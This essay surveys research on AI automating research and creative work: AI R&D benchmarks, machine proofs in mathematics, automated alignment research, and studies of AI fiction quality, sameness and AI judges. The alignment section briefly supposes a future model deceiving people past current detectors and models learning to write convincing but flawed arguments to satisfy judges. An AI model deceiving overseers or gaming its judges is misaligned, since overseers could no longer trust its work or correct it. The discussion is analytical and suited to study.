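Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a new training method that would match one in a recent paper they had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time, and the best achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The test compares the agents with a published success, leaving out the many human attempts that failed before anyone wrote a paper, and it covers only one method so far. Even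 so, the agents fell well short despite having a score to guide them, which suggests that a missing score is not their only difficulty.

Evaluating complete AI research projects takes more than reading the final paper, because a fluent paper can describe an experiment that the code did not run. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that an automatic reviewer cannot be trusted on its own, and uses reviewers who can also examine the materials behind a paper.

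### Solved problems and mathematical understanding

Proof assistants can check answers in mathematics, but people still dispute whether the answer is the goal. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but objected that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, when solving them is only a proxy for understanding.

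The argument is an instance of Goodhart's law. For most of history, a person who solved a famous problem had to understand something new, which other people could then learn, so a solved problem was good evidence of new understanding. If a company can produce the proof without anybody gaining the insight, a solved problem is much weaker evidence. In OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication, for example, the model settled a question from the 1970s along the way, and nobody at the company noticed.

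One reply is that understanding can come after the proof. Outside researchers had an exposition of OpenAI's faster multiplication method within weeks, and they had something definite to explain. Knowing the answer is also useful. OpenAI's later proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4 covers every possible method, including undiscovered ones, so nobody needs to spend years looking for one with an exponent of 2. Someone using a theorem to design a code or check a program may only need to know that it is true.

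These replies show that a machine proof can lead to understanding, but not that it usually will. Explaining a proof takes skilled people's time, and they may fall behind if machines produce proofs faster than people can read them. The choice of problems also matters, because a company that wants attention will favour famous ones, while mathematicians might learn more from a modest question that connects two subjects. The medallists' concern would weaken if mathematicians regularly used ideas from machine proofs to solve other problems themselves. People could observe this over the next few years, though measuring it would take much longer than counting solved problems.

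### Automating alignment research

*Alignment research* studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Some developers hope AI will do much of this research, so that the research keeps pace with the systems it is meant to make safe. Anthropic's project on weak teachers and strong students showed how fast agents can work when a server scores their methods, but much alignment research has no such score.

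*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that clear-cut measures cannot capture progress on many safety questions, and Baig and colleagues cite it for this point. Part of the reason is that the research often concerns systems that do not exist yet. Suppose an agent proposes a way to detect deception and shows that it works on every current model. A more capable model might deceive people in a way that no current model can, and nobody can test in advance whether the method would still work. People have to rely on an argument that the old results will carry over.

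Several groups are trying to measure how well models handle such arguments. Baig and colleagues call for reliable measurements of the hard-to-verify parts of safety research, citing Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026). They also describe a dataset by Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues in which experts rate arguments on questions with no known answer. Both the dataset and TASTE ultimately depend on people's judgement, so errors in that judgement carry over to both.

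The optimistic view is that people can judge such work even if they could not have produced it. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, argued in 2022 that evaluating alignment research is easier than doing it. Similarly, a referee may need only an afternoon to find the gap in an argument that took a year to write, and a reader can tell that a story is dull without being able to write a better one. If this holds for alignment, AI systems could produce many ideas and people could keep the good ones. Other AI systems could help by pointing out flaws for people to check.

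Initial agreement among the experts in TASTE was only 53%. However, they were judging proposals, which give a reader much less to examine than finished studies do, and they spent little time on each one. Agreement among the confident experts also improved after a discussion. The results show that quick judgements of alignment ideas are unreliable, but they do not show that careful judgements of finished work would be unreliable too.

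Even if judging research is easier than producing it, judges must still catch the errors that matter, and keep catching them when models train on their verdicts. If researchers reward a model for arguments they find convincing, it may learn to write convincing arguments whose flaws are hard to see, much as models trained on rubrics learned to satisfy the judge. In a field with experiments, a failed replication would eventually expose such flaws, but with the deception detector, people might discover them only after relying on it.

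## AI and creative work

A magazine editor considering AI fiction might first ask whether readers would enjoy a particular story. Before printing a hundred such stories, the editor would also need to know whether they differ enough from one another. A more ambitious editor would hope to occasionally publish a story that changes what readers look for in fiction. Readers' enjoyment of one story doesn't show that a model can meet either of these further aims, because it could write one excellent story and then give slight variations of it to everyone who asks.

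### Blind comparisons with professional writers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) contains the most detailed comparison of human and AI writing. The researchers asked 28 writers, nearly all from American master of fine arts (MFA) programmes, to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of acclaimed authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They gave three models that are now old (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) the same instructions, which named the author and specified the content in detail. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated members of the public then compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. For each pair, they chose which excerpt was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The writers never judged their own work.

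The researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. The table gives the odds that readers chose the AI excerpt divided by the odds that they chose the human one, so a figure above 1 means readers favoured the AI excerpt.

| | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, closeness to style | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| Prompted models, writing quality | 0.13 | 1.82 |
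| Fine-tuned model, closeness to style | 8.16 | 16.65 |
| Fine-tuned model, writing quality | 1.87 | 5.42 |

These ratios overstate the preferences because each is the square of the odds of choosing one excerpt over the other. In the last row, MFA-trained readers chose the AI excerpt about 58% of the time, and general readers about 70%. Fine-tuning therefore turned the MFA-trained readers' strong preference for human prose into a slight preference for AI prose. General readers had already preferred the AI prose for quality before fine-tuning.

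In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analysed the reasons readers gave for their choices. General readers mostly praised flow and clarity, and often chose the excerpt that was easier to follow. Experts wrote about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and whether an image served the passage's meaning. They also disliked clichés, which fine-tuning reduced. The AI detector Pangram recognised 97% of the excerpts from prompted models as AI-written, but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models.

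The experts agreed unusually well on the quality of the fine-tuned excerpts, with a kappa of 0.67, compared with 0.12 for general readers and 0.17 for reviewers of scientific papers. They usually picked the same excerpt from a pair, even though human and AI writers won almost equally often. But the experts had similar training, so some of this agreement may come from a shared bias.

The contest suited the model in some ways. It had trained on everything the author had published, while the human writers had to imitate someone else's voice instead of using their own. The instructions supplied the content, so neither the model nor the writers had to think of a story worth telling. The results show that a fine-tuned model can write a page of convincing literary prose, but not that it can plan a novel.

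General readers have also preferred AI prose when the model had no special training. In *Bot or not*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had adults read a story by either a person or ChatGPT. The published version had 1,682 participants and six stories. Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). Other participants guessed who had written each story and did no better than chance. Those with more experience of AI guessed better, but those with more experience of fiction did not. Even with so many readers, three different human stories might have reversed the result.

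The fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran a similar test in 2025 with eight stories of about 350 words, four by established fantasy writers and four by ChatGPT. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that readers preferred the AI stories and could not reliably identify them. Lawrence had run the same kind of test two years earlier and concluded that people still had an advantage, according to Brandywine Books' *Fiction Throwdown*.

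Readers have preferred human work to AI work in some tests with longer texts. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), keen readers of fiction compared human and machine translations of 8,000-word book excerpts. They preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 close comparisons. When they read the excerpts through, they preferred it in 19 of 30 cases, which could be chance. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), five readers compared scripts by people with scripts by an AI system, and preferred the human script 47 times and the AI script 21 times, with 7 ties. But the one professional screenwriter among them chose the AI script in 9 of 15 pairs, so experts do not always like AI writing less than other readers do.

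Holloway reports in *News Summary* that Chakrabarty also studied more than 14,000 self-published books and found that those with signs of AI writing sold fewer copies. The lower sales may be weak evidence about the prose, because authors who save time by using AI may also spend less on editing and advertising. The judges of a 2026 contest for AI fiction were lukewarm. The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who was "not upset to have spent my time reading" the best entries and thought careful editing could make them worth rereading.

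Outside an experiment, readers usually know or assume who wrote a story, and this can change their opinion of it. Sears and Weisberg told some participants the truth about the author and misled others. Readers rated a story higher when they believed its author was human, whoever had actually written it. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes a similar bias that persisted when researchers tried to reduce it. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect, with average ratings of 4.72 for stories labelled as human-written and 4.52 for those labelled as AI-written. But it had only about 250 readers, too few to rule out a modest preference for stories labelled as human-written.

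Suspicion of AI use alone can harm authors. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) notes that authors have lost publishing deals after people accused them of it.

### Whether AI stories are too much alike

In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported an experiment in which some writers could get story ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with this help more highly, especially those by less creative writers, so each writer had a good reason to accept the help. But it also made the group's stories more alike.

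Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for the same problem in the models themselves. They collected requests that have many good answers, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and had each model answer 100 of them 50 times each. A program converted every answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The researchers then scored how similar the lists were. Identical answers score 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. For 79% of the requests, a model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

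Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests make a poor baseline. Two descriptions of an iPhone case will be similar because both describe an iPhone case. When they compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, 20 to 32% of the pairs still had similarity scores above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained. But nobody had asked people to answer the same requests, so the figures can't show that models are less varied than human writers.

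Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models and sorted them by content. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and the next most common image, a sculptor, appeared in 18.4%. Some answers offered several images. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so these figures exaggerate how repetitive the models are in general.

In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to name the company whose AI had written a story or article. Claude Opus 5.5 was right about 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, so the three companies' models do not all write in the same way. This is still consistent with the findings above, because a judge can identify a company from a single text only if its models have habits that recur from one text to the next, a kind of sameness.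 For eight other companies, the best accuracy was 35%, and the judges usually mistook one Chinese model, Kimi K3, for Claude.

Similarities between stories can also be hard to notice when reading them one at a time. After the 2026 fiction contest, someone suggested that many of the entries were allegories about AI, which none of the judges had expected or looked for.

Some readers don't want variety. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), more than a third of 500,000 conversations with ChatGPT involved creating fiction. Heavy users accounted for much of this fiction, and some of them repeatedly asked for versions of the same story.

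### How preference training can narrow a model's writing

People who compare answers may slightly favour the more familiar one, a tendency that researchers call *typicality bias*. Even a small bias can greatly reduce variety, as the metaphors about time can illustrate with invented numbers:

1. Before preference training, a model compares time to a river in 50% of its answers, a weaver in 30% and a glacier in 20%. All three metaphors are equally good.
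2. Raters choose the river over the glacier 55% of the time, and the weaver over the glacier 52% of the time, only because they are more familiar.
3. The reward model turns these choices into scores. If the glacier scores 0, the weaver scores 0.08 and the river 0.20.
4. Reinforcement learning raises the average score, while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting point. The best balance between the two is

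new share ∝ old share × e^(score/β)

With β = 0.1, training multiplies the river's share by about 7.4 and the weaver's by about 2.2, then rescales all three shares so that they add up to 100%. The river's share of answers rises from 50% to 81%, while the weaver's falls to 15% and the glacier's to 4%. A second round with the same scores would raise the river's share to about 94%.

Preference training is probably not the only cause. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, used an unrelated model to measure how predictable two small models' stories were at each stage of training. Zephyr's stories became 25% less surprising per word fragment when it learned to imitate example answers, and preference training added nothing further. OLMo-2 showed the same pattern with a smaller drop. When each family's own trained model was used for the measurement, however, the stories became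 still more predictable after preference training. These results concern the predictability of individual stories, and predictable stories could still have different plots.

### Restoring variety

The simplest remedy is to make a model choose its words more randomly. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which allows more randomness but excludes words that the model considers very unlikely compared with its first choice. 61% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier work in which more randomness made stories only slightly more novel but noticeably less coherent. When they tried to get less predictable stories from Zephyr for a follow-up experiment, so many broke down that they could not make a clean comparison.

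Changing the request seems to work better. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably made answers more varied. One possible reason, based on the metaphors they collected, is that the models could produce rarer images but rarely chose one when they gave a single answer. Some models listed several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 images in the collection appeared only in those lists.

However, a wider spread does not show that readers would want the extra metaphors. When AI models replayed Picbreeder with a thousand personalities, unreadable grey patterns helped raise the measured variety. An editor who asks for twenty plots instead of one also has to read all twenty or find a capable judge to do it.

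Fine-tuning on individual authors improved quality, and thirty models, each trained on a different author, should write in thirty different styles. But those styles already exist, and a magazine looking for a new voice would have no books in that voice to train a model on.

### AI judges and empty prose

A model can usefully choose among those twenty plots only if it can tell good writing from writing that merely looks literary. In August 2025 Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, found that GPT-5 often could not. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (The Star, 2026) reports that he began with three plain sentences about a man walking in the rain who sees a surveillance camera. He rewrote them repeatedly, adding references to the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked the model to rate each version out of ten. It gave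 high marks to near-nonsense such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum".

The models still did this when they reasoned before answering, and so did later versions up to GPT-5.4, from March 2026. After Heilig published the first results, GPT began to call some of his phrases a "literary experiment". He suspected that OpenAI had taught it to recognise those phrases, which would correct the model's answers to known examples without improving its taste.

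The pattern resembles the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Unusual words and vivid images are often signs of ambitious prose, so a judge can learn to reward them, and a text made almost entirely of them will then score very well. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge, doubts that people judge very differently. Having people rate the same sentences without knowing their source would help settle whether they do.

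Smaller models can fail more completely. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked their models to choose between a story and the same words in random order. Every model passed when asked which text was "better". When asked which was "more creative", all the trained versions failed, and one chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. The researchers had worried that training would also teach judges to prefer predictable stories. They found little sign of that, but could not rule out a shift of about five percentage points between the most different stories.

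Heilig's published tests seem to stop at GPT-5.4, so it is unknown whether the leading models of late 2026 would praise the same nonsense. Other evidence about recent judges is mixed. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 was 94% accurate at telling whether a person or an AI had written a text, but a judge can recognise AI prose without detecting that it is empty. In the translation study, every automatic judge favoured the machine version, although readers preferred the human one. Epoch's staff also found in November that models preferred their own work to better work by people, though the tasks did not include fiction.

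Judging is also harder when readers disagree. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer and found that AI judges matched human ratings less well when people's tastes differed. An experimental story may divide readers in this way, with a few who love it and many who do not.

### Whether a machine can change what readers value

Even a perfect judge of today's taste might not be enough to train a model to keep writing good stories. A story's value depends partly on what its readers have already read. When a story succeeds, other writers copy it, and readers come to expect what once surprised them. The old criteria then rank new stories badly. A model that keeps optimising for them writes stories that people would have admired some years ago, and the more of these it writes, the sooner readers tire of them. Retraining helps only after somebody else has written the new kind of story.

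Standards for good writing change. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who describes how "Show, don't tell", the slogan of American writing programmes in the 1940s and 1950s, gave way to "Find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s. A judge trained on the earlier advice might have marked down a talkative narrator whom later teachers would have praised. Writing about AI has dated even faster. An essay in The Republic of Letters looks back at literary work that used AI and at jokes from just before the pandemic, presented as scripts by a bot forced to watch a thousand hours of television. It finds that some of the techniques no longer work, or now work differently.

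The argument gives weaker support to the conclusion that machines can only follow, because human writers also learn from existing books. A Booker Prizes essay describes originality as the combination of existing stories, forms and styles in strange new ways, and imagines an AI novel winning the prize under a pseudonym. If that is all originality requires, a model trained on far more writing than any person has read should have an advantage. A defender of human writers can reply that most new combinations are worthless, and that the difficulty is noticing which one deserves a whole book. A method such as novelty search can reward a story for being different, but it still needs a measure of which differences matter.

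Readers' standards may also change even without an AI masterpiece. The summary of The New Yorker's *What If Readers Like A.I.-Generated Fiction?* notes that economic and technological changes have altered people's relationship with literature before. *AI Fiction in the Wild* describes a possible "solipsistic reader-writer", who makes and reads stories in a closed conversation with a machine. Such a person might come to value a story for how closely it fits their wishes, and care less about whether others would admire it.

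AI writing has already changed some people's standards, partly by making them value what it lacks. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of their expert writers after telling them which excerpts were by AI. Many lost confidence in their own judgement, and some began to see the process and the writer's intention as the purpose of writing, rather than the quality of the prose. In the translation study, readers treated dashes as a sign of AI and so misjudged who had translated a passage. AI caused both changes in taste, but neither shows that people have adopted a new standard from a machine's work.

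Researchers could test the argument by collecting AI and human stories that readers rate equally today, then asking new readers to rate them in ten years. If models only follow current taste, their stories should lose more appeal than the human ones. Researchers could also train a model only on books and reviews from before 1910. If it rated the influential novels of the following decades poorly, that would show how far standards had moved. If its own writing resembled those novels' innovations, or if present-day readers found it new and good, then learning from existing work would be enough to go beyond that work.

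The most direct evidence of a new standard would be a technique that first appeared in AI fiction, was then taken up by human writers, and was valued by readers who didn't know where it came from. Researchers would have to allow for the quantity of AI text, since people copy phrases they see often, whether or not they admire them. They would also need to know who chose the original story, because if an editor had picked it from ten thousand others, the new standard might have come from the editor.
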